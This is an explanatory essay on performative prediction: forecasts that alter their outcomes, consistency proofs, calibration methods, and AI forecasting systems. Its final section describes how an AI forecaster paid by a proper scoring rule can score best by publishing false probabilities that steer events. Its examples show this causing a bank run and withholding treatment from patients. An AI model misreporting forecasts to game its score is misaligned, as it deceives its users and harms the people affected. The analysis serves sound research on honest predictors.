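# Forecasts that change what they predict: can a forecasting system with influence be used to improve outcomes?

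## What does it mean for a forecast to change its own outcome?

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, often with a probability, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 30% chance that the governing party loses the election. People usually judge a forecaster by comparing the forecasts with the results. This works well for rain, because a weather forecast doesn't affect whether it rains. But people act on forecasts about elections, bank deposits, share prices and epidemics, and their actions help cause the results.

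A *performative forecast* is a forecast that influences the outcome it predicts. The term comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is a sentence that performs an act instead of describing one, as "I apologize" does. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the machine-learning research on such forecasts to a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues. Sociologists and philosophers had written about the effect long before.

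### The path from forecast to outcome

A forecast changes its own outcome through people who hear it, change their beliefs, and act in ways that alter the outcome. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives three examples: inflation forecasts affect inflation by changing how consumers behave, crime forecasts affect crime by changing where the police go, and mortality forecasts affect mortality by changing who uses healthcare. A forecast has no such effect if nobody believes it, or if the people who believe it can't act on it. A rain forecast leads people to take umbrellas, but this doesn't affect whether it rains. Whether a forecast is performative therefore depends on its audience and subject as much as on the forecast itself.

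The forecaster's influence can come from three places, most obviously the published forecast itself. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe drivers leaving a concert with a navigation app that shows a small country road as the fastest way home. So many of them take it that the road jams and is no longer the fastest. The drivers aren't trying to fool the app, which is why the survey does not treat the whole subject as a case of Goodhart's law, the economists' rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

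People also react to knowing that a forecaster exists, even before it has produced a forecast about them. For example, a bank might use a statistical model to estimate which borrowers will default. A high estimate can lead the bank to charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. But customers who merely know that the bank has such a model may change their payment habits to look safer, and then the patterns the model learned from old records no longer hold. Kehrenberg and colleagues think this problem is harder than the interest-rate effect, which the bank could deal with by making a separate estimate for each rate. A forecaster's reputation also affects how people react. A warning about a bank from a newspaper with a long record of being right will presumably lead more depositors to withdraw their money than the same warning from a crank. Depositors may also draw their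 own conclusions if a newspaper that prints a figure every week suddenly stops.

Finally, a forecaster can affect the outcome through actions other than forecasting. A newspaper could forecast a run on a bank and then withdraw its own deposits. Hudson, in a comment on the discussion forum LessWrong, observes that predictors able to act on the world can make their own predictions more accurate, and counts it in favour of purely predictive models that by default they can only predict. The same idea is behind the *oracle*, an AI system that only answers questions. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) discusses oracles as a proposed design for safer AI. Restricting a system to answering questions prevents it from taking other actions, but it can still affect outcomes because people read its answers and know that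 it exists.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in the *Oxford Handbook of Analytical Sociology*, quotes his definition, in which "a false definition of the situation" prompts new behaviour that makes the false belief true. Merton illustrated it with an imaginary bank set in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it is about to fail. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because no bank keeps all its deposits in cash. Merton applied the idea mainly to racial discrimination, where the belief that a group is unfit for a job keeps its members out of that job and so prevents them from disproving the belief.

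The philosopher of science Karl Popper called something close to this the "Oedipus effect". In the Greek myth, an oracle foretells that Oedipus will kill his father and marry his mother, and the family's attempts to escape the prophecy lead him to do both. The blog Philosophy by the Way (2019) quotes Popper's later explanation of the term: "the influence of a prediction upon the event predicted". The handbook chapter lists the term as a renaming of Merton's idea, but Popper's definition is broader because the prediction need not start out false, and its influence can make it either more or less likely to come true. Popper once thought the effect distinguished the social sciences from the natural sciences, but he dropped that view when he noticed that in biology, too, expectations help bring about what is expected.

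A *self-fulfilling forecast* helps make itself come true, as when a warning of a bank run starts one. A *self-defeating forecast* makes itself wrong, as when drivers crowd onto the route the navigation app predicted would be fastest and slow it down. Neither term implies that the outcome is good or bad. In the Bible, Jonah's forecast that Nineveh will be destroyed is self-defeating, but it helps save the city because the inhabitants mend their ways after hearing it.

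### Influence and accuracy in numbers

Oesterheld and colleagues describe a forecast's influence with a function f, which we can call the *response function*. If the forecaster publishes the probability p, then f(p) is the true probability of the event. For tomorrow's rain, f is constant. If the true chance is 30%, then f(p) = 0.3 for every p. If people can affect the event, f may rise or fall with p, or jump. In their model, the forecaster knows f, but the person who asks for the forecast does not.

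A *consistent forecast*, or fixed point, is a forecast that is true after people have reacted to it, so that f(p) = p. If publishing a 60% chance of a strike leaves the chance of a strike at exactly 60%, the forecast is consistent. Oesterheld and colleagues take this as their standard of honesty, arguing that a reader can conclude nothing from p if the distance between p and f(p) could be anything. They also call every fixed point "self-fulfilling", which blurs the distinction between forecasts that help make themselves true and forecasts that are simply correct. A correct 30% forecast of rain is consistent, even though publishing it doesn't affect the chance of rain. Whether a response function has a consistent forecast depends on its shape.

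*Calibration* means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a weather forecaster is calibrated, it rains on 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain. Checking this takes many forecasts. Forecasts can be calibrated and still nearly useless, as when a forecaster gives the yearly average chance of rain every day.

Some scores reward more than calibration. The simplest is the *Brier loss*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A 70% forecast of rain has a loss of 0.09 if it rains, since (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, and 0.49 if it stays dry.

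The Brier loss is an instance of a *proper scoring rule*, a way of paying for forecasts under which honest reporting earns the most, provided that the forecast has no influence on the outcome. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%. If she reports 70%, her expected loss is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates to 90%, it rises to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. In general, for a true probability q and a report p,

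expected Brier loss = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is zero only when the report equals the true probability, q. The second measures how uncertain the event is, and the forecaster can't change it as long as her report doesn't affect q. When the forecast is performative, q becomes f(p), so the report affects both terms.

Proper scoring rules are used to train AI systems as well as to pay human experts. Another such rule, the logarithmic score, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Oesterheld and colleagues note that, with the sign reversed, this score is the loss that developers use to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

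### A bank run and an intensive-care ward

Two invented cases show how different response functions can be. In the first, from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI system publishes the probability p that a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers use the figure to decide whether to withdraw their money. The true probability then becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

| Published probability of a run | True probability after publication |
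|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 24.6% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 82.1% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 94.6% |

A higher published figure always produces a higher chance of a run, which is the mechanism Merton described. At 10%, 60% and 90%, one of the brackets in the formula is zero, so the published figure is exactly right. At other values it is off by a few points. The top row gives the chance of a run after the newspaper announces that there will be none. The formula doesn't cover the case where the newspaper prints nothing. The curve is an illustration and isn't based on data from real depositors.

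In the other case, from Hudson, an intensive-care unit gives extra care to every patient whose forecast chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, mortality is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. The response function is a step function, with f(p) = 0.9 for forecasts up to and including 70% and f(p) = 0.2 for higher forecasts. A forecast of 90% would be correct under ordinary care, but it triggers the extra care, which lowers mortality to 20% and makes the forecast 70 points too high.

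In the bank example, nobody directs how readers react, and the newspaper may well wish that they would stay calm. The hospital wants the reaction to its forecast and has a written rule to produce it. Real institutions use forecasts this way too. Kehrenberg and colleagues cite an example from earlier work in which some American school districts predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate so that teachers can step in and prove the prediction wrong.

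### Forecast and advice

The ward example also shows why a forecast is different from advice. "This patient has a 90% chance of dying" is a forecast. A single number like this has to assume some treatment, and the doctor may not know which. To make a decision, she needs to know what will happen under each option, as in "This patient has a 90% chance of dying on ordinary care and a 20% chance with extra care." A set of forecasts like this, one for each action the recipient might take, is a *conditional forecast*.

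The word "if" in a forecast can also mislead. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post of November 2026, separates conditional questions from causal ones and remarks that people who ask the first usually want an answer to the second. Suppose that in a hospital's old records, patients who received extra care died more often than the rest because doctors reserved it for the sickest. A forecaster using those records could report a high death rate "if the patient receives extra care" and be right about the frequencies. But the forecast would badly mislead a doctor who wanted to know what the care would do for her patient.

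### AI forecasters and their customers

For most of its history, this subject concerned pollsters, economists and prophets. It has become more pressing because software now forecasts roughly as well as the best people, and far more cheaply. An AI forecaster is usually a large language model inside a program that guides it through long research step by step. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from July 2026, describes a trial of one sold by the start-up FutureSearch. The blogger asked how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The answer, 7%, took five minutes and cost $8. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human "superforecaster", one of a small group with exceptional forecasting records, gave 5 to 10%. The agreement is reassuring, but nobody can score these forecasts until 2040.

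Questions that have already resolved provide better evidence. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament on a forecasting website, for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. The Hindustan Times reported the result but noted that the human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world and that the cup looks only four months ahead. Metaculus has also run a more demanding comparison, between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published in December, reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.935). Their lead had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026),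 a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, cites a July finding by the Forecasting Research Institute that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans on its own benchmark. AI systems and skilled humans seem roughly equal, at least on plain forecasts. On conditional questions, the institute found about a year ago that AI systems did significantly worse, and the experts Astral Codex Ten spoke to thought AI systems were still behind the top humans on such questions.

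Customers are already buying AI forecasts. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that hedge funds are the quickest buyers. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of the British start-up Mantic, told the news agency AFP, which wrote the article, that clients already use its forecasts in trading decisions, and that this is "probably already having a small impact" on markets. Mantic also supplies a large American company with scenarios for the regulation of its industry, and has worked for the British government. These are a seller's claims about his own product, but they describe paying customers who believe forecasts and act on them. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, so few people will ever act on the same one. A system that charges a few dollars can give the same forecast to thousands of people in an afternoon,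 and if they all act on it, the effects add up.

The tournaments do not test how well a system predicts outcomes that its own forecasts influence. The cup's questions included the price of Brent crude and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak beyond the passengers of one ship, and an entry in a forecasting contest has almost no effect on either. A high score on such questions is good evidence of skill at predicting events from the outside, but much weaker evidence of how a system will do when its forecast is one of the causes.

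## Can a public forecast be correct once people have reacted to it?

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) begins its history of this question with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people's reactions to a published forecast can make it wrong. Correcting the forecast for those reactions doesn't obviously help, because people will react to the corrected forecast too.

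Two papers published in 1954 showed that at least one public forecast will still be right after everyone has reacted to it, as long as the reaction is continuous. A reaction is continuous if a small change in the forecast causes only a small change in the outcome. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* studied the price of a commodity. Herbert Simon studied elections, where a poll may attract voters to the leading candidate (the bandwagon effect) or to the one who is behind (the underdog effect).

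In the commodity model, as *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) describes it, the market price depends on the price that suppliers expect, which depends on the public forecast P. The actual price is therefore R(P), where R is a response function with a price in place of a probability. The forecaster needs a P for which R(P) = P. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that publication adds no obstacle in principle, and that the main difficulties of social forecasting are those a forecaster would face even if he kept the forecast to himself.

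### Why a consistent forecast exists

To prove this for a single probability, let g(p) = f(p) − p, the amount by which the true probability exceeds the published one.

- If the forecaster publishes 0, the true probability can't be lower than that, so g(0) ≥ 0.
- If the forecaster publishes 1, the true probability can't be higher than that, so g(1) ≤ 0.
- If f is continuous, then g is continuous too. A continuous function that starts at or above zero and ends at or below zero must equal zero somewhere on the way. At that point f(p) = p, so the forecast is consistent.

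In the bank-run example, g is 8.1 percentage points at a forecast of 0% and −5.4 points at a forecast of 100%, so it must cross zero in between.

The proof works whether people go along with the forecast or against it. In the example of the navigation app and the country road, everyone takes the road if the app gives a 0% chance of a jam, so it jams, and everyone avoids it if the app gives 100%, so it stays clear. As the published figure rises from 0% to 100%, fewer drivers take the road. If their number falls smoothly, then at some figure just enough of them take it to make that figure right. Morgenstern was right that a forecast can defeat itself, but it doesn't follow that every forecast must.

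The simple proof doesn't work when there are more than two possible outcomes. A forecast for an election with three candidates consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, and we can draw all such forecasts as the points of a triangle. A triangle doesn't have two ends between which a function must cross zero. The 1954 papers relied instead on a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. It applies to any set of points that is bounded, includes its own edges, and contains the straight line between any two of its points. Every continuous function from such a set into itself leaves at least one point where it was. For example, if you crumple a map of a park and drop it on the ground inside the park, some point on the map lies exactly above the place it represents. The theorem implies that if people's response to forecasts is continuous, at least one forecast is consistent, however many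 outcomes there are, but it doesn't show how to find that forecast.

### Three correct forecasts of the same bank run

There may also be more than one consistent forecast. In the bank-run example, the newspaper would be right whether it published 10%, 60% or 90%, but the depositors would much prefer 10%. Consistency doesn't settle which forecast to publish, or who should decide.

The three forecasts differ in what happens if the newspaper starts with a figure slightly off from one of them and tries to correct it. Suppose the newspaper publishes a figure every week, learns from experience how likely a run was, and publishes that probability the following week, with readers reacting the same way each time.

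| Number of updates | Starting from 55% | Starting from 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 65% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 66.0% |
| 5 | 45.4% | 72.1% |
| 10 | 22.3% | 82.7% |
| 20 | 10.0% | 89.9% |

Both newspapers start five points from a correct forecast of 60%, and both end up far away from it. The reason is the slope of f, which measures how much the true probability changes when the published figure changes a little. Close to a consistent forecast p*,

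f(p) − p* ≈ slope × (p − p*),

so each update multiplies the distance from p* by the slope. In this example the slope is 0.4 at 10%, 1.225 at 60% and 0.64 at 90%. A one-point error near 10% shrinks to 0.4 points after one update, and a one-point error near 60% grows to about 1.2 points. A consistent forecast is *stable* if small errors shrink in this way, which happens when the slope is between −1 and 1.

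The unstable forecast lies between two stable ones because of how the curve of f crosses the line on which the true probability equals the published one. The curve starts above this line and ends below it, so it first crosses downwards, with a slope below 1. To cross a second time it has to come back up, with a slope above 1, and then it has to cross downwards again. A smooth curve that never touches the line without crossing it therefore has an odd number of consistent forecasts, and every second one is unstable.

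Instability matters much less to a newspaper that publishes only once. If it publishes 61%, the true probability is 61.2%, and nobody could notice the difference. But a forecaster who learns by trial and error will almost never settle on 60%, even though 60% is as correct as the other two forecasts.

If the public's reaction is weak enough, there is only one consistent forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues use a theorem by Stefan Banach, which applies when a change in the forecast never changes the true probability by more than a fixed fraction of that change. Repeatedly updating the forecast then leads to the consistent one from any starting point. The bank-run curve does not meet this condition because it is too steep around 60%.

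When people react against a forecast, as the drivers do, a continuous response has exactly one consistent forecast, because f(p) falls as p rises and so can equal p only once. But updating the forecast to match each new result can overshoot. If the slope of f is −1.5 there, publishing a forecast two points above the consistent one puts the true probability three points below it. Publishing that figure next puts the true probability 4.5 points above, and the errors keep growing. The app would then alternate between sending everyone down the road and sending nobody, although a correct forecast exists.

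### Reactions that jump

All of this depends on continuity, but many institutions react to forecasts in jumps. In Hudson's intensive-care example, a forecast above 70% triggers extra care, which cuts mortality from 90% to 20%. No forecast is consistent, because actual mortality is higher than any forecast of 70% or less and lower than any forecast above 70%. As the forecast passes 70%, g jumps from 20 points to about −50 points without passing through zero.

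The hospital could restore continuity by making its rule gradual. It could give extra care to nobody with a forecast of 65% or less, to everybody with a forecast of 75% or more, and to a steadily rising share of patients in between, chosen by lot. A forecast of about 68% would then be correct, because about 31% of the patients with that forecast would get extra care and about 68% of the whole group would die. But the hospital would have withheld extra care from more than two thirds of these patients. It would do far better to keep the sharp threshold and issue an incorrect forecast of 90%, since all of them would then get extra care.

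Sharp thresholds are common because people have to turn forecasts into decisions. Perdomo's example is school counsellors who give extra attention to pupils whose predicted probability falls below a fixed cut-off. He notes that nearly all the machine-learning research on finding stable forecasts had avoided this problem by assuming some form of continuity.

Voters may also react in jumps, an objection to Simon's result that the philosopher Michael Scriven raised in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965). He points out that the predicted winner of a two-way race changes at 50%. Suppose a candidate would get 53% of the vote without a forecast, but some of his supporters, 5% of the electorate, want him to have a respectable result and don't want him to win. If a pollster predicts that he will get more than 50%, they switch to his opponent and he gets 48%. If the pollster predicts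 50% or less, they stay and he gets 53%. No published figure can be right. If the group were only 2% of the electorate, he would still win after they switched, and a forecast of 51% would be correct. Scriven's objection works only if the group that switches is larger than the candidate's margin above 50%.

Scriven thought it highly plausible that such jumps sometimes occur in elections. A jump requires many voters to believe the forecast and change their minds at the same figure. Voters who know that polls can be several points out have less reason to react very differently to 49% and 51%, so real responses are probably smoother than in his example. Vote shares are never strictly continuous, because votes are whole numbers. This matters little in a large electorate if each small change in the forecast moves only a few votes, because some forecast will then be very nearly right.

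### One person who refuses to be predicted

A single person can make a correct public forecast impossible more easily than an electorate can. Scriven calls someone "contrapredictive" if they care more about proving the forecaster wrong than about anything they could gain by choosing on the merits. If you announce that such a person will turn their head to the left, they turn it to the right, and vice versa. Those are the only two possible yes-or-no forecasts, so neither can be correct once announced.

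Scriven argues that he can defy even a probabilistic forecast. If you predict that he will choose certain options r% of the time, he can choose them (100 − r)% of the time instead. This works for every forecast except 50%, where his response matches the forecast. His rule is the response function f(p) = 1 − p, which is continuous, so the 1954 proof applies to it. To defy a 50% forecast as well, he needs an extra rule, such as always turning left when he hears "50%". A determined person can therefore defy every possible forecast, but only with a rule like this, which makes the response function discontinuous.

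Scriven tried to prove the stronger claim that such a person is unpredictable even when the forecaster keeps the forecast secret. He argued that if the person has the same information as the forecaster and enough computing power, they can work out the forecast and then do something else. This would reverse Grunberg and Modigliani's conclusion, since publication would no longer be the source of the problem.

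Lewis and Richardson replied in 1966 in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*. They accepted that a person can defy an announced forecast, but found a hidden assumption in the argument about secret ones. The forecaster must do enough calculation to account for whatever the defier will calculate, and the defier must do enough to reproduce the forecaster's work, so the amount each needs depends on how much the other does. Scriven assumed that both can finish their calculations when matched against each other. Lewis and Richardson call this the "Compatibility Premise" and saw no reason to believe it. If only the forecaster finishes, the secret forecast is correct. If the forecaster doesn't finish, they have only a guess, so there is no forecast to defy. Scriven's argument therefore shows only that for any given forecaster there could be some person who is too hard to predict. He had wanted to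 show that there could be a person whom no forecaster can predict.

I find no weakness in the reply as far as secret forecasts go, but it doesn't help a forecaster who publishes.

 A reader who sees the forecast in the newspaper has nothing to calculate.

### What the forecaster has to know

Even when there is a forecast that would stay correct after people react to it, the forecaster has to find it. Palacio-Vera objects that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know every equation of the market, including how much suppliers will believe the forecast. Different degrees of belief change how suppliers respond, and so change which forecast is correct.

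In the bank run example, the accuracy of a forecast depends heavily on how much readers trust the newspaper. Suppose the formula describes readers who fully accept the published figure, but the actual readers start out thinking that the chance of a run is 10% and move only halfway towards whatever the newspaper prints. If it publishes 90%, they come to believe 50%, and the true chance of a run is 47.6%. The 90% forecast, exactly right for fully trusting readers, is now more than 40 points too high. With these readers, 10% is the only consistent forecast. The bank's accounts don't show how readers will respond, and their response will change as the newspaper's reputation grows.

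Palacio-Vera built a model to examine how well a forecaster can do without this knowledge. In the model, two types of people choose between two actions. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers avoiding a crowded road. "Trackers" do what they expect most others to do, like depositors in a bank run. After each round, people adjust their expectations based on what happened.

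If everyone is a hermit and people correct only part of their last error, behaviour swings back and forth by smaller and smaller amounts. It settles at a level that depends on people's incentives, not on what they first expected. A forecaster who announces this level will eventually be right, even if people only partly believe the announcement and the forecaster doesn't know how much they believe it. If people correct their whole error every time, the swings never shrink. Being right eventually is a weaker success than the one in the 1954 papers, because the forecast can be wrong for many rounds first.

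If everyone is a tracker, any forecast that everyone fully believes comes true. The response function is then f(p) = p for every p, and the forecaster needs credibility more than knowledge. Without full credibility, the public forecast fails. Palacio-Vera imagines a forecaster who announces that 7/8 of the people will cooperate, knowing that the actual share will be half of whatever he announces. His private prediction of 7/16 is right, but announcing it instead would change the outcome.

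Results for whole markets are less encouraging. Palacio-Vera reports a 1964 study by Rothschild of farm prices, which tend to swing because farmers must decide what to grow before they know what it will sell for. In that study, the price settles if the public forecast is perfect and the market is stable, but never reaches its equilibrium if the forecast is imperfect. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, took up Grunberg and Modigliani's question in a model where many goods are traded under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecast is based on a very narrow class of data. Correct forecasts are therefore still possible in markets, but without the guarantee that the simpler model seemed to offer.

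It can even be hard to tell which way a market will react. If an investor with Warren Buffett's reputation predicts that private-equity firms, which buy stakes in companies not listed on a stock exchange, will do badly, other investors may believe him and withdraw their money. The value of the firms then falls, and the forecast looks right. But the firms now have less money to invest, and if they are any good at choosing companies, they drop their weakest prospects, which raises the average return on what they buy. The forecast is then self-fulfilling for prices this year but self-defeating for returns a few years later. A forecaster who wants to correct for the reaction therefore has to specify which quantity the forecast is about, and when. This example is speculative and would be difficult to test, because many other things also affect returns.

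### Being right on average

A forecaster who can't be right every time might still be right on average over many forecasts. Perdomo shows that this is always possible, even if the forecaster doesn't know the response function and the function has jumps. To achieve this, the forecaster has to randomise the forecasts.

His method builds on *online calibration*, a family of procedures for someone who makes a series of forecasts and sees each outcome before making the next forecast. These procedures keep the accumulated errors small even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. The public's reactions can't be harder to handle than such an opponent's choices, so the procedures also work when the forecasts influence the outcomes.

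One of them, called K29, works roughly as follows. Before each new forecast, the forecaster takes every probability p she might publish and adds up her past errors, giving more weight to forecasts close to p. Call the total S(p). If S(p) is positive, the event has happened more often than she forecast, so her forecasts near p were too low, and if it is negative, they were too high. She then publishes a p for which S(p) = 0, where her past errors cancel out. If S is positive at both ends of the scale, she can publish 100%, and if it is negative at both ends, she can publish 0%. In either case, her next error can't be in the same direction as the existing total.

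S is continuous, so when it has opposite signs at the two ends, it must equal zero somewhere between them. The 1954 proof uses the same reasoning, but here the forecaster constructs S from her own records and can make sure that it is continuous. The proof therefore no longer needs any assumption about how the public reacts.

To build a forecasting system for new cases from this procedure, Perdomo runs it for n rounds and saves the forecasting rule from each. For every new person, the system picks one saved rule at random and publishes its forecast. The calibration error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so running four times as many rounds halves it. The forecasts can be calibrated within groups, such as smokers of a certain age, as well as overall.

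The guarantee holds if forecasts influence outcomes, but not if they influence the characteristics on which they are based, as when bank customers change their payment habits because they know about a credit model. People must also keep responding to forecasts in the same way after the training rounds. The system learns by giving forecasts to real people and observing what happens to them, which may be hard to justify in a hospital.

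### Calibrated forecasts with bad results

Forecasts in the intensive-care unit can be right on average and still lead to many avoidable deaths. Suppose there are 700 patients of the type described earlier. The system gives 500 of them a forecast of 70%, which leaves them on ordinary care, and 450 die. It gives the other 200 a forecast of 71%, which triggers the extra care, and 40 die. In total, 490 of the 700 patients (70%) die, and the average forecast is 70.3%. An inspector who groups all forecasts of about 70% together would find them almost perfectly calibrated. But if every patient had received a forecast of 71% or more, and the hospital had room to treat them all, only 140 would have died.

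The calibrated system therefore leads to 350 more deaths than a system whose forecasts are at least 51 points too high. This can happen without anyone intending it. The system learns to raise its forecasts when they are clearly below the threshold, because more patients die than it forecast, and to lower them when they are clearly above it, because fewer die. The errors cancel only right at the threshold, with five in seven patients' forecasts just below it and two in seven just above.

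A stricter inspector could find the problem by checking the two forecasts separately. Of the patients with a forecast of 70%, 90% died, compared with 20% of those with a forecast of 71%. Perdomo's guarantee for such cases covers only tests that treat nearly equal forecasts nearly alike, and this test does not. The inspector would also need to know or guess that something important happens between 70% and 71%. She could learn that from the hospital's written rule, but the equivalent threshold for voters or depositors isn't written down.

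Calibrated forecasts can also fall short when they are judged by accuracy, and not by how many patients survive, as in the ward example. Perdomo considers an event whose true probability is always one point higher than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point lower if the forecast is above 50%. No single forecast is consistent, because every forecast is off by one point. But a forecaster who switches at random between 50% and a figure very slightly above it is right on average, and would pass any test that can't separate the two figures.

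Her calibrated forecasts have a Brier loss of about 0.25, the same as she would get by forecasting a coin toss, and no fixed forecast does worse. They look reasonable only if we take the outcomes as given, because 50% is the best forecast for an event that happens half the time. But her forecasts influence the event, and if she always said 0%, it would happen 1% of the time and her loss would be only 0.01. Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster in such a setting has to steer outcomes as well as match them.

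Accuracy alone doesn't determine which outcome to steer toward. If a forecast of 0% leads to 1% of pupils dropping out of school, and a forecast of 100% leads to 99% dropping out, both forecasts have a Brier loss of 0.01.

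## Does rewarding accuracy keep an influential predictor honest?

Suppose the newspaper in the bank-run example pays its forecaster according to her Brier loss, and she knows how readers will react to any figure she publishes. Since her report p moves the true probability to f(p), her expected loss is

expected Brier loss = (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The second term, the uncertainty of the outcome, is 0.25 for an event with a 50% chance, 0.09 at 10% or 90%, and zero when the event is certain to happen or certain not to. A forecaster with influence may score better by accepting some error if that makes the outcome more certain.

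### Why a false forecast can score better

Suppose that talk of a strike makes a strike more likely, and that the response function is

f(p) = 0.3 + 0.3(p − 0.3).

Each extra point in the forecast adds 0.3 points to the true probability. The only consistent forecast is 30%.

| Published probability | True probability | Squared error | Uncertainty of outcome | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
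| 0% | 21% | 0.044 | 0.166 | 0.210 |
| 15% | 25.5% | 0.011 | 0.190 | 0.201 |
| 25% | 28.5% | 0.001 | 0.204 | 0.205 |
| 30% | 30% | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 40% | 33% | 0.005 | 0.221 | 0.226 |

The best-scoring forecast is 15%, which is half the honest forecast and 10.5 points below the true probability it produces. Even a forecast of 0% scores as well as the honest one.

A small lie is almost free. If the forecaster says 29% instead of 30%, the true probability falls to 29.7% and her forecast is off by 0.7 points, which adds 0.00005 to her loss. But the outcome is now slightly more certain, which saves her 0.0012, about 25 times as much. As she moves further from 30%, the cost of the error grows with its square and eventually catches up. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero shows where this happens:

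p − f(p) = slope of f × (p − 0.5).

At 15%, both sides equal −10.5 points. Honesty is the best policy only when the left side is zero. This requires either a slope of zero, so that a small change in the report has no influence, or a report of 50%, where a small change in the true probability hardly affects the uncertainty.

The direction of the lie does not depend on which outcome people want. Suppose that warnings of an epidemic make people careful, so that each extra point in the forecast lowers the true probability by 0.4 points. If the consistent forecast is 30%, the best-scoring report is about 34%, and this exaggeration helps the public slightly by lowering the risk to about 28%. But if the consistent forecast is 70%, the best-scoring report is about 66%, which understates the danger and raises the risk to about 72%. In both cases the forecaster moves the true probability further from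 50%.

A reader who knew the response function could calculate the true 25.5% from the published 15%. But in the model of Oesterheld and colleagues, only the forecaster knows this function. If readers started correcting the published figure, they would also react to it differently, which would change the response function.

### The bank run and the intensive-care ward

In the bank-run example, the same incentive leads to a much worse result.

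| Published probability of a run | True probability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The forecaster gets the lowest loss, about 0.054, by announcing that a run is certain. The run then happens 94.6% of the time. She could have made an honest forecast of 10%, and the bank would then have escaped a run nine times out of ten. She chose her forecast to minimize her loss, not to harm the bank. If announcing that there would be no run had reduced the chance of one to 5%, she would have announced that instead.

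If she refuses to publish anything false and chooses only among the three consistent forecasts, she would never choose 60% and would have no preference between 10% and 90%, even though the difference matters to depositors. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that a consistent forecast that lies between others never has the best score under any strictly proper scoring rule (one under which honesty is the only best report when forecasts have no influence). Hudson warns that the preference for predictable outcomes, taken to its limit, poses an existential risk because dead people are more predictable than living ones, although a forecaster would need far more influence than a newspaper has to cause such an outcome.

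In the intensive-care ward, the best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, the highest figure that doesn't trigger extra care. Mortality is then 90%, and the expected loss is 0.2² + 0.09 = 0.13. A forecast of 71% triggers extra care, which lowers mortality to 20%, but the expected loss rises to 0.51² + 0.16 = 0.42. A hospital that chose its forecasting system by Brier loss alone would therefore choose one whose forecasts leave every patient without extra care.

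### How large the error can be

No proper scoring rule removes the problem for every response function. To show this, Oesterheld and colleagues start with readers who make every forecast come true, so that f(p) = p. Every forecast is then honest, but under any strictly proper rule some honest forecasts score better than others. With the Brier loss, for example, 0% scores better than 30%. If the readers' reaction is then slightly weaker, so that only the 30% forecast still comes exactly true, the 0% forecast becomes a little wrong. Its score barely changes, however, so it still scores better than 30%.

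They also prove that such cases are typical. If we draw a smooth response function at random from a family that favours no particular value or slope, the best-scoring report is almost never consistent, except possibly when it puts a probability of 0% or 100% on some outcome. Such a family gives no weight to exactly flat functions, so the theorem doesn't apply to rain. It also doesn't establish how large the error will be, which could be as little as a hundredth of a point.

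The size of the error depends on how strongly people react to the forecast. Since no report is more than 50 points from 50%, the equation above implies that the error under the Brier loss can't exceed half the steepest slope of f. For the strike, with a slope of 0.3, the limit is 15 points. For a pollster whose forecasts move voters by 0.02 points for every point forecast, this error would be at most one point, less than the ordinary error of a poll. If the response function is a straight line with a slope above 0.5, the best-scoring report is always 0% or 100%.

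The logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models, leaves less room for lying. The gap between the best-scoring report and the true probability is at most about 0.22 times the slope, or just under 7 points for the strike. The best-scoring report in that case is about 20.5%, which makes the true probability about 27%. The logarithmic score also gives a forecast of 0% an infinite penalty if the event happens, so a forecaster who maximises this score doesn't claim certainty about something that could go either way, though she often does under the Brier loss.

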